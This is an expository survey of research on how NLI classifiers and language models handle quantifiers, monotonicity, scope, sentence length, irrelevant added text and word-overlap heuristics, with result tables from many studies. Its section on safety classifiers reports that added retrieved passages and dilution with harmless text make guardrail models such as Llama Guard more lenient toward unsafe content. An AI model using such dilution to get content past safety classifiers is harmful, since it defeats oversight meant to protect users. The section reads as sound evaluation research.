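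*Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 37 of the 346 problems in FraCaS test monotonicity. One more correct answer would raise the score on those 37 by 2.7 percentage points. Yanaka and colleagues therefore built MED, a much larger test with 5,382 pairs, each labelled entailment or non-entailment.

Yanaka and colleagues started from existing sentences, used a program to work out the direction of each phrase, and asked online workers to make a marked phrase more specific. For example, "Tom hardly ever listens to music" became "Tom hardly ever listens to rock 'n' roll". The direction determined each pair's label, which three other workers then checked by judging the pair themselves. All three agreed with the computed label for only 3,354 of the 15,339 pairs. Yanaka and colleagues kept those, and swapped premise and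 hypothesis in many of them to get more pairs with the opposite label. They also added 1,314 problems from linguistics publications and earlier test sets, including the 37 from FraCaS.

The low agreement suggests that some of these inferences are hard or unnatural for people too. "I saw a dog" logically entails "I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes", but few people would draw that conclusion.

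These are the percentages that BERT got right, before and after extra training on about 36,000 generated pairs from Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *HELP*:

| | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common label for that direction | 65.5 | 63.3 |
| BERT trained on MultiNLI | 82.7 | 22.8 |
| BERT trained on MultiNLI and HELP | 76.0 | 70.3 |

Random guessing between two labels would score 50 percent, so BERT's 22.8 percent means it applied something close to the opposite of the correct rule. Its training data contained almost nothing to correct this, since Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in MultiNLI's training set. They don't report a separate score for FraCaS, but on a set of 1,314 problems that includes it, BERT trained on MultiNLI got 74.5 percent of the upward problems and 33.8 percent of the downward ones right.

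Downward accuracy rose by 47.5 points with HELP, but scores for particular kinds of problem show that BERT had not learned the general principle. The first example below is invented, and the others are taken or adapted from Yanaka and colleagues:

| Direction and change | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | MultiNLI | With HELP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward, "and" | Tom bought bread and milk | Tom bought bread | entailment | 94.3 | 88.0 |
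| Upward, "or" | Every man sang | Every man sang or danced | entailment | 4.2 | 32.3 |
| Downward, "and" | You don't like love stories and sad endings | You don't like love stories | non-entailment | 24.5 | 40.6 |
| Downward, "or" | Not many campers got sunburned or caught a cold | Not many campers caught a cold | entailment | 80.4 | 40.6 |
| Upward because two downward expressions cancel out | Every cook who is not a young woman resigned | Every cook who is not a woman resigned | entailment | 74.2 | 28.7 |

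Before training on HELP, the scores fit the rule that a hypothesis is entailed only if it is shorter than the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the bread, the campers and the cooks, but the wrong answer for the singers and the love stories. After this training, BERT did much worse on sentences like the one about the cooks. It may have learned that "every" and "not" reverse the direction of entailment, but not that two reversals cancel out.

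In another experiment, Yanaka and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 HELP pairs with varying shares of upward and downward inferences. BERT did better on whichever direction was more common in the training data and worse on the other. So it seems to have learned which direction was more common and to have made little use of the words that determine it.

The word "few" caused particular trouble. BERT and four older models all failed on the same 394 problems, 148 of which were downward inferences with "few". When Yanaka and colleagues replaced "few" with "a few", which permits upward inferences, BERT gave the same answers as before.

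The correct labels for "few" can also depend on how it is defined. Suppose there are ten dogs, three of them terriers, and only the terriers bark. Under the condition Cui and colleagues use, "Few dogs bark" is true and "Few terriers bark" is false, so the first does not entail the second. Yanaka and colleagues treat "few" as downward in both positions, which is correct if it means "fewer than some fixed number". BERT's errors on the second position, as in "Few dogs bark" and "Few dogs bark loudly", are errors under either definition, because "few" is downward there in both.

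A program can usually find the direction from the structure of the sentence. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) describes a rule-based tagger that agreed with MED on the direction of the changed phrase in 88.3 percent of pairs. Its rules had been revised twice using MED, so the figure might be lower on new sentences.

### Why ordinary test sets hardly show the problem

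Cui and colleagues searched six NLI test sets for quantifiers and found one in about a tenth of the hypotheses. They then compared accuracy on those hypotheses with accuracy on all of them:

| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| All hypotheses | 84.4 | 87.3 |
| Hypotheses with a quantifier | 83.3 | 85.5 |
| With "most" (78 hypotheses) | 74.4 | 80.9 |
| With "few" (46 hypotheses) | 73.9 | 78.3 |

The overall gap is only one or two points because "all", "some" and exact numbers make up about 90 percent of the quantifiers. "Most" and "few" together make up 4 percent, so a ten-point drop on them lowers the average by 0.4 points. The scores for these two words are imprecise because a single answer changes the score by 1.3 points for "most" and 2.2 for "few".

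A quantifier also doesn't have to affect the label. Cui and colleagues looked at all 27 cases with percentages and found that the premise and hypothesis usually contained the same percentage. A classifier can get such pairs right without knowing what the percentage means.

For a stricter test, they built GQNLI, which has 30 premises and 300 hypotheses. They wrote 100 pairs by hand, choosing ones that a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI got wrong or was unsure about. Then they made variants by changing words other than the quantifiers. The three labels are equally common, so guessing earns 33.3 percent. Here are some of the results:

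| Model | Accuracy on GQNLI |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI | 28.2 |
| BERT trained on four NLI datasets | 30.0 |
| RoBERTa trained on four NLI datasets | 39.3 |
| DeBERTa-v3 trained on three NLI datasets | 48.0 |

The pairs are difficult partly because the label depends on the quantifiers. In one premise, there are six dogs, and three brown dogs, a black dog and a white dog are running. The hypothesis "Some dogs sit" is neutral because nothing is known about the sixth dog. To infer this, a classifier has to recognize that the five running dogs are among the six.

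But the scores are also lower because Cui and colleagues selected the pairs against RoBERTa's answers, which helps explain why that model scored below chance. The other models weren't used in the selection, but most had similar training and may share RoBERTa's weaknesses. So DeBERTa's score of 48 percent doesn't mean that it misreads half of all quantifiers. Small differences between models are also unreliable, because the 300 pairs are variants of only 100.

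Cui and colleagues conclude that quantifiers are especially difficult when combined with negation. Their scores don't support this well, since ten of the eleven models they tested did better on the pairs with a negation cue than on GQNLI as a whole. There is somewhat stronger evidence that models have difficulty with pairs that require relating a set to its subsets, like the one about the dogs. Seven of the eleven models did worse on those than on the rest.

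### Six children in red and green

In another GQNLI premise, six children are standing on a mountain. Two thirds wear red tops and one third wear green. The hypothesis is that between 80 and 90 percent of the children do not wear red tops.

Two thirds of six is four, so two children, or 33.3 percent, are not in red. The hypothesis is true only if five of the six are without a red top, since 5/6, or 83.3 percent, is the only possible share in the range. The premise therefore contradicts the hypothesis.

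A version of DeBERTa-v3 correctly answered "contradiction". When Cui and colleagues changed red to beige and green to cyan, the model answered incorrectly, although the arithmetic was the same. Its correct answer on the original pair was therefore not good evidence that it had worked out the proportions.

The same model's average hides a preference for one label. On pairs that require relating sets to subsets, it got 86.7 percent of the neutral ones right but only 17.2 percent of the others. Part of its training data combined "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, which Cui and colleagues think biased its answers.

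### Syllogisms and the models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models have replaced the ones that Yanaka, Cui and their colleagues tested. Much of the recent work on quantifiers uses syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. From "No footballer is a swimmer" and "Some swimmers are gardeners", it follows that some gardeners are not footballers, because at least one swimmer is a gardener and that person can't be a footballer. Deciding whether a syllogism is valid is like NLI with two premises and two labels.

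Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Half of these used invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", so that knowledge of the world could not help. Six models got more than 95 percent right, led by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 99.6 percent. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters got 51.9 percent, slightly less than the 52.5 percent it would have got by calling every syllogism invalid. Larger models did not always score higher, since GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters got 99.5 percent and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion got 69.8 percent.

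People often accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion, as in "All flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers". Poddar and colleagues tested models for this belief bias by comparing their scores on syllogisms where logic and believability agree with their scores on syllogisms where the two conflict. The gap was under 2 points for the four best models and 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters.

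The large gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, and their totals imply that 64 of the 82 "agreeing" syllogisms are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 "conflicting" ones. A program that labeled every syllogism invalid would therefore show a gap of 52 points, even though it ignored believability. This Llama model labeled 84 percent of the valid syllogisms invalid, and that tendency alone would produce a gap of about 43 points.

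SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, included a syllogism task in 2026. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) report in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* that Gemini 3 Flash judged 98.4 percent of the English arguments correctly when given them directly. Its errors included accepting plausible but invalid conclusions and rejecting valid arguments with phrases like "a number of". Accuracy was 100 percent when the model instead rewrote each argument in a standard form, such as "All B are A", and a simple rule-based program judged whether it was valid.

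The competition's combined score makes this difference look much larger. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the formula, in which the content effect (CE) measures how unevenly a system's accuracy is spread over valid, invalid, plausible and implausible arguments:

$$\text{Combined score} = \frac{\text{Accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{CE})}$$

Gemini's content effect of 2.13 was enough to reduce its score from 98.4 to about 46, while the version with rules kept its 100.

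Small models can also do well with suitable training. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on arguments that used abstract placeholders instead of real things, and it reached 96.3 percent on the English task. Specialized content may still be a problem. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models that were given no examples scored between 23 and 70 percent on biomedical syllogisms.

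Standard syllogisms use only "all", "no" and "some", so near-perfect scores on them leave "most" and "fewer than five" untested. None of these works reports a current model's score on GQNLI or MED. The closest recent result is on another quantifier test, FRoG-Hard. In *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026), six training runs of a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 52 or 66 percent, depending on the random starting point. A single run could therefore have been misleading about what the model can learn.

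### When two quantifiers compete for scope

A sentence with two quantifiers can have two meanings. "Every child climbed a tree" usually means that each child climbed some tree, not necessarily the same one. This is the surface reading, in which the first quantifier takes wider scope. In the inverse reading, all the children climbed the same tree.

The NLI label can depend on how the premise is read. The hypothesis "All the children climbed the same tree" is neutral on the surface reading and entailed on the inverse reading. "Every child climbed at least one tree" is entailed on both, so it is a safer test item.

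Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, placed ambiguous sentences such as "Every child climbed a tree" after short stories that fit one reading or the other. They then measured how probable each sentence was under seven small, old models, including BERT, GPT-2 and an early Llama. In English, all seven gave "Every child climbed a tree" a higher probability after a story that fit the surface reading, consistent with people's preferences.

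For "A child climbed every tree", people again prefer the surface reading, in which a single child climbed all the trees, but four of the seven models clearly preferred the inverse reading, in which different children climbed different trees. A general preference for stories about different children in different trees would explain both results, even if the models were insensitive to the order of the quantifiers.

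Scope also matters when people give instructions to software. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) discusses the question "What activities does each gym offer?", which could ask for a separate list for each gym or only for the activities all the gyms share. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) has an example in which every rover can guarantee never to enter a hazardous area. On the surface reading, each rover may avoid a different area and still enter the others. On the inverse reading, there is at least one area that all the rovers can stay out of.

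## Long sentences and irrelevant added text

Every sentence has a length, so anyone can break down a test score by length. The result is hard to interpret because long sentences usually also have more clauses, greater distances between related words and rarer constructions, any of which could make a classifier fail.

### Scores by sentence length

Warstadt and Bowman plotted the MCC against sentence length for the tagged CoLA sentences. BERT's and GPT's scores fell steadily with length, except at the extremes. Sentences of one to three words did not fit the trend, and Warstadt and Bowman suggest that they may give a classifier too little information. On the longest sentences, BERT's score rose slightly, though not reliably, and was considerably higher than GPT's. The recurrent network's scores were more erratic but also dropped with length.

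This doesn't show that length caused the drop. The sentences tagged "simple", on which all three classifiers did best, have no modifiers or embedded clauses, so they are mostly short. Relative clauses and embedded questions, which were hard for all three, add words. A classifier that was unaffected by length but bad at embedded questions could produce much the same curve.

In other tasks, accuracy rises with length or stays flat, depending on what the extra words contain. *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities* (2026) tests whether language models can identify a writer's native language from their English. Accuracy generally rose as the models received more of each text, often with large gains between 50 and 150 words, presumably because each new sentence can contain another clue. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), two small open models classified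 descriptions of conflict events in Nigeria. The correlation between a description's length and errors was practically zero for both models (−0.055 and 0.005).

### Separating length from structure

*STRUCTURALCOST* (2026), a dataset of human reading times, uses matched sentences to separate distance from embedding. Here is an invented pair of the same type:

- The nurse from the clinic downtown smiled.
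- The nurse who the doctor met smiled.

Both sentences have four words between "nurse" and "smiled", but only the one about the doctor has a second subject and verb among those words. If readers slow down more on that sentence, distance can't be the reason. To measure distance alone, the dataset compares prepositional phrases of 0, 4 and 9 words, and the same design would work for a classifier.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests language models on center-embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another. Accuracy fell in a straight line with nesting depth for every model that answered without reasoning, across the Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude families. Deeper sentences are also longer, so this result has the same problem as the CoLA curve. But the test also compares plausible and implausible sentences with identical structures. The models did about equally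 well on both at the first two levels of nesting, then relied increasingly on plausibility. Claude's median gap between the two was 26.8 points. Length can't explain that gap, and the models seem to have guessed who did what from what usually happens.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, looked for a link between complex syntax and errors on math word problems. They gave each question a complexity score:

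$$\frac{\text{intervening content words}}{\text{content words}} + \frac{\text{peak open expectations}}{\text{question length}} + \text{content words}$$

Content words here are nouns, names, numbers and verbs. The first fraction counts the content words between a word and the word it depends on. An open expectation is something the reader is still waiting for, such as a verb after a subject.

Williamson and colleagues describe the score as independent of length, but its last term is a raw count that grows with the length of the question. They count five content words and one intervening word in "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", so the last term adds 5 to the score and the first adds only 0.2.

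The tests covered five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all now outdated. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the questions Llama 3 got wrong had an average score of 28.1, compared with 23.5 for those it got right. The other four models showed similar gaps. On MultiArith, whose problems have simpler and more uniform wording, three of the five models showed a tiny gap in the opposite direction. The score mostly counts content words, so the gaps on GSM8K may only mean that the missed questions were longer, and longer problems often need more steps.

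Williamson and colleagues also had Llama 3 rewrite each question a model had missed so that its structure resembled that of one the model had answered correctly. Llama 3's own accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.4 to 83.3 percent, and gains across all models and datasets ranged from 0.5 to 15.5 points. This is better evidence that wording matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of syntax. They rewrote only the missed questions, so accuracy could not fall. Rewriting the others too would have shown how many correct answers became wrong with new wording.

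### Adding words that change nothing

A more controlled method is to keep the original sentence and add text that can't affect the label. Naik and colleagues used a simple fact of logic: joining a statement to something that is always true doesn't change when the statement is true. If $h$ is the hypothesis, then

$$h \wedge \text{True} = h$$

"The country's history has been turbulent and true is true" follows from a premise exactly when "The country's history has been turbulent" does. Adding "and true is true" also leaves the contradiction and neutral labels unchanged, and adding it to the premise instead changes none of the three labels.

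They made three new versions of every pair in MultiNLI's development set:

| Test | Added text | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" | end of the hypothesis |
| Negation | "and false is not true" | end of the hypothesis |
| Length | "and true is true", five times | end of the premise |

Each test targets a suspected weakness. Of the errors that Naik and colleagues sorted, 29 percent involved word overlap, because the model tended to answer "entailment" when the two sentences shared many words and "neutral" when they shared few. If five of a hypothesis's six words also occur in the premise, adding four words that don't occur there lowers the overlap from 83 to 50 percent, so a classifier that relies on overlap should move toward "neutral". The negation test adds "not", which is common in the contradictions of NLI datasets. The length test adds 20 words to the premise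 and targets a rarer problem, since only 3 percent of the errors seemed to come from a premise much longer than its hypothesis.

Three annotators labeled a sample to check whether the odd sentences might confuse people too. Their labels matched the originals 91 percent of the time on the word-overlap test and 85 percent on the length test, similar to the agreement on MultiNLI. Naik and colleagues give no figure for the negation test.

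These are the accuracies of the six models, all now outdated, on the part of the development set with the same genres as the training data. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

| Model | Original | Word overlap | Negation | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal (stacked recurrent network) | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 |
| Chen and colleagues (recurrent, gated attention) | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 |
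| Balazs and colleagues (recurrent, attention) | 71.3 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 |
| InferSent (recurrent) | 70.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 |
| Plain recurrent network | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 |
| Word vectors without word order | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 |

The negation test lowered accuracy most for four of the six models, but "not" doesn't seem to be the main reason. The word-overlap test adds a phrase with no negation, yet it lowered each model's accuracy by half to six sevenths as much as the negation test did. A classifier that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction should also have produced more false contradictions, but Naik and colleagues found no such increase. All the models gave more false "neutral" answers, as the overlap explanation predicts. False "neutral" answers made up 83 percent of the plain recurrent network's errors on the word-overlap test, compared with 38.5 percent on the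 original pairs.

Naik and colleagues then retrained two of the models on the original training data plus a copy of every pair with "and false is not true" added. The plain recurrent network's accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4 to 68.9 percent, almost its original level. But it fell to 49.0 percent when they changed the added phrase to "green is not red", because the network had learned to ignore only the first phrase.

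### The same tests on BERT and its successors

Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, repeated the tests with BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pre-trained model of that period:

| Model | Original | Word overlap | Negation | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 |
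| BERT | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 |

Adding twenty words to the premise lowered these models' scores by at most 2.5 points, while adding four words to the hypothesis lowered them by 18 to 26. Length itself therefore caused little trouble, at least on this scale, and the position of the added words mattered far more than their number.

A follow-up test casts doubt on the overlap explanation too. Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" to the hypothesis between one and five times. Each repetition lowers the share of words the hypothesis has in common with the premise, so accuracy should have kept falling. Instead, XLNet's accuracy dropped by about 20 percent with one copy, then rose with each further copy almost to its original level. The other two models behaved similarly.

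The models also made different mistakes on the negation test. Over 90 percent of BERT's and XLNet's errors were entailments labeled neutral, while most of RoBERTa's were neutral pairs labeled entailment. The same phrase had opposite effects on similar models, which is hard to explain by a shortcut they all learned from the same data.

### A classifier with nothing but the cues

In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) built a classifier from the cues that Naik and colleagues had identified. Its inputs were the words the two sentences share, the words found only in the hypothesis, the degree of overlap, the presence of "not" or "n't", and the difference in length. It ignored word order and still scored 65.4 percent on MultiNLI, compared with 84.5 percent for BERT.

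If the added phrases do their damage by disrupting these cues, this classifier should suffer most, because it has nothing else to go on. He and colleagues report an F1 score for each label. For entailment, this combines precision $P$ (the share of the classifier's "entailment" answers that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of real entailments that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100, with the average of the three labels added:

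| Test and classifier | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, BERT | 19.2 | 59.4 | 83.3 | 54.0 |
| Word overlap, cues only | 56.7 | 57.8 | 50.1 | 54.9 |
| Negation, BERT | 2.4 | 56.5 | 81.1 | 46.7 |
| Negation, cues only | 37.5 | 57.3 | 45.0 | 46.6 |

BERT almost stopped recognizing entailments, while the cue classifier still found a fair number. Their average scores ended up level, although BERT had started 19 points ahead. According to He and colleagues, the cue classifier didn't drop much. That seems right for word overlap but a little generous for negation, where its average F1 is about 19 points below its ordinary accuracy. The two measures aren't identical, but they should be close when the labels are about equally common. The cue classifier did fail when its cues pointed to the wrong label, with an F1 of 0 for non-entailment on pairs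 with high overlap but no entailment.

He et al. conclude that the phrases may affect models in some other way. Hardly anyone writes "and true is true", so the training data doesn't teach a network how to respond to it. BERT's reaction could be a side effect of how it handles unfamiliar input. He et al. also trained versions of BERT to rely less on known cues, but the best of these raised the entailment score on the negation test only from 2.4 to 17.9.

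A low score on these tests therefore shows that a classifier is fragile, but not that it uses overlap or negation as a shortcut. To show that, a tester needs to compare the results with those for a similar phrase without "not", the same phrase in other positions, and several different phrases. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) introduces some of this variation in its version of the tests for large language models. It picks at random from six negated phrases, including "and no square is a circle", and inserts repeated phrases like "and red is red" at different positions.

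### Changes that cancel out

Language models of 2026 look almost immune to irrelevant text if we consider only their average accuracy. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of invented words, made of random letters, in front of exam questions. They asked each question 20 times with such text and 20 times without it. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the share of correct answers to question $i$, then the average of $\Delta_i$ is the change in accuracy, and instability is the average size of the change in either direction:

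$$\text{Instability} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

This is close to the score that Otmakhova and colleagues used for negation, but it is based on repeated answers. Zhang and colleagues also subtracted an estimate of the variation due to chance. These are some of the results on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, for models using little or no reasoning:

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Average drop on the worst-affected tenth |
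|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy hardly changed because its gains on some questions nearly offset its losses on others. Different models changed on different questions. The average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so a tester can't use one model to find the questions where another is vulnerable.

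Adding ten tokens was enough to change some answers, and the effect generally grew with more text. For GPT-5.5, however, the drop on the worst-affected questions leveled off after 100 tokens. The answers that changed with 10 tokens were mostly to different questions from those that changed with 10,000. Reasoning helped considerably. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1, an older model, to reason step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3.

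But irrelevant text can also shorten a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a few hundred added tokens shortened the average reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18 percent, and longer additions shortened it by 50 percent. Accuracy fell mainly on problems of medium or high difficulty.

These results are a reason to be cautious when an average barely changes. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested models on prompts that each contained many items. Adding "The grass is green. There and back again." seven times to each item more than doubled the length but left the average success rate about the same. This rules out a large general effect of length in this range, but individual answers may still have changed in both directions.

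A classifier can change its label even when the words stay the same. Software often pads short texts with blank tokens to match the length of longer ones, so that it can process them together. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) reports that padding changed the label in 40 percent of cases, on average, for 15 classifiers fine-tuned from GPT-2. The padding had shifted the numbers that mark each word's position. Renumbering the real words reduced the changes to one in 29,463, but five of the 15 classifiers then gave every text the same label. Such a classifier is perfectly stable but useless, so stability has to be judged together with accuracy.

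### Safety classifiers and retrieved documents

Many chatbots look up documents and insert them into the prompt before answering. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects safety classifiers, which label a user's request or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. The tests covered three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. For each of 6,795 harmful requests, the researchers compared the label before and after adding five harmless Wikipedia passages.

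Adding the passages changed the label for 10.9 percent of requests on average, with a range of 3 to 24 percent across classifiers, and for 8.4 percent of replies to those requests. On average, 72 percent of the changes on harmful requests went from right to wrong. This alone doesn't show a bias toward "safe", because a classifier that is usually right has more correct labels to lose. But on 1,569 harmless requests, only a third of the changes were for the worse. This means that about 70 percent of the changes in both groups went from "unsafe" to "safe", so the passages made the classifiers more lenient rather than just adding noise.

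Adding one passage caused most of the changes, and adding ten caused few more, so She et al. doubt that length is the main cause. Random passages also caused changes, in some classifiers more than relevant ones did. Telling the classifiers to ignore retrieved documents reduced the changes in most cases, but for four of the five, a larger share of the changes on harmful requests were then for the worse. More reasoning lowered gpt-oss-120b's rate of change by only 0.5 points for requests and 1.5 for replies.

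Ten passages may total only a couple of thousand words. *LongGuard* (2026) tests texts of up to 32,000 words and finds much larger losses. As length increased from 250 to 32,000 words, the share of unsafe texts that safety classifiers caught fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of safe texts they labeled correctly fell by 1.3 points.

*LongGuard* also separates the effect of length from the effect of dilution, which usually occur together because an unsafe passage makes up a smaller share of a longer text. Detection fell from 76.0 to 25.1 percent when harmless text filled the extra space, but only from 85.4 to 67.5 percent when copies of the unsafe passage filled it. Length itself therefore has some effect, but dilution by harmless text accounts for most of the drop.

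### Classifiers with a fixed reading window

Some classifiers never see the end of a long text. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, studied Laya, a small public classifier based on ModernBERT. By default it reads 512 tokens, including the question and the possible labels, and drops the rest. Khan and T hid short texts with known labels, usually 20 to 60 tokens long, in documents of 1,800 tokens. The rest was office boilerplate about matters such as room bookings and badge rules. They tested Laya as released and two fine-tuned versions:

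| Position of the relevant text | As released | Fine-tuned on short texts | Fine-tuned on short and long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60.5 | 81.9 | 84.2 |
| After 100 tokens of boilerplate | 38.4 | 34.5 | 74.0 |
| Beyond the window | 26.4 | 27.2 | 27.2 |

The top two rows show results with the window enlarged so that Laya could read the whole document. The figures for text beyond the window are what we would expect from guessing (27.0 percent). The released version gave its chosen label an average probability of 0.57 whether or not it had seen the relevant text, so its output doesn't show when it has missed that text.

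The 100 tokens of boilerplate did more harm than Khan and T had predicted. They had expected less because nothing was missing from the input. They suggest that Laya classifies the document as a whole, so a text that is mostly boilerplate looks unremarkable, but they didn't test this. Their regular test sets would not have revealed the problem, because the longest text in them had 312 tokens.

Training on long texts seems to solve most of the problem, but the gain depends on the filler. The long training texts also used office boilerplate, though with different sentences. With that kind of filler, the version trained on long texts beat the version trained only on short texts by 27.6 points when the relevant text was inside the window. Its lead was 13.2 points with encyclopedia sentences, and it had no lead with texts from Laya's other tasks, such as fault reports around a customer's complaint.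 Like the recurrent network that Naik and colleagues retrained, it had partly learned to ignore a particular kind of added text.

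## Word overlap and familiar sentence patterns as substitutes for syntax

Ordinary sentence pairs can directly test whether a classifier relies on word overlap if every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise and the label depends on the grammar. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains all the words of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it. Strange additions like "and true is true" can't show whether a classifier relies on word overlap.

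### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated 30,000 pairs of this kind. Their test suite, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets three heuristics, or rules of thumb, that a classifier might follow instead of using the grammar:

| Heuristic | What it treats as entailed | Gives the right label | Gives the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Anything made from the premise's words | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
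| Subsequence | Any unbroken stretch of the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit of the premise | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

For each heuristic, HANS has five templates where the heuristic gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs per template. The nouns are people, such as doctors and lawyers, who could plausibly do any of the described actions to each other, so a classifier can't reject a hypothesis for being absurd. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction is often unclear in these pairs. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't rule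 out that the lawyer also visited the doctors.

Training on MultiNLI encourages a classifier to learn these heuristics. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can get these right by using another shortcut and treating a missing negation as a sign of contradiction. That leaves 128 clear counterexamples among 392,702 training pairs.

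BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84 percent on MultiNLI's own test set. These are its scores on HANS, where guessing earns 50:

| Heuristic | Pairs where the heuristic is right | Pairs where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 |

Three older models scored even lower, between 1 and 11 percent, on most of the pairs where the heuristics are wrong. All four models are now outdated.

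The difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain this pattern. Online workers got only 76 percent of a sample right, but they did about equally well on entailment (75 percent) and non-entailment (77 percent). Three linguists averaged 97 percent.

The scores fit the heuristics, as McCoy and colleagues say, but they would also fit a classifier that labeled any short sentence about doctors and lawyers "entailment". HANS alone can't rule this out, because its hypotheses use only words from their premises. It would need similar sentences with low overlap for comparison.

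### A hundred copies of one model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. All the copies started from the same pre-trained BERT. They differed only in the random starting weights of the small output layer and in the order of the training examples. These are the percentages they got right on MultiNLI and on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong label:

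| Test | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI development set | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| All non-entailed overlap pairs | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| Swap: The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Extra phrase: The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Passive: The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0 | 4 | 1 |

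On MultiNLI, the copies also agreed on individual answers. Any two gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the sentence pairs on average, and all 100 got the same 526 of the 9,815 pairs wrong. Some of those 526 have high word overlap but are not entailments, which is modest evidence from natural sentences that BERT relies on overlap.

So rules that work equally well on MultiNLI can perform very differently on the swapped sentences, and chance events in training decide which rule a copy learns. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work on the same copies. That work found that copies that used syntax and copies that relied on word overlap lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of low training loss with higher loss between them.

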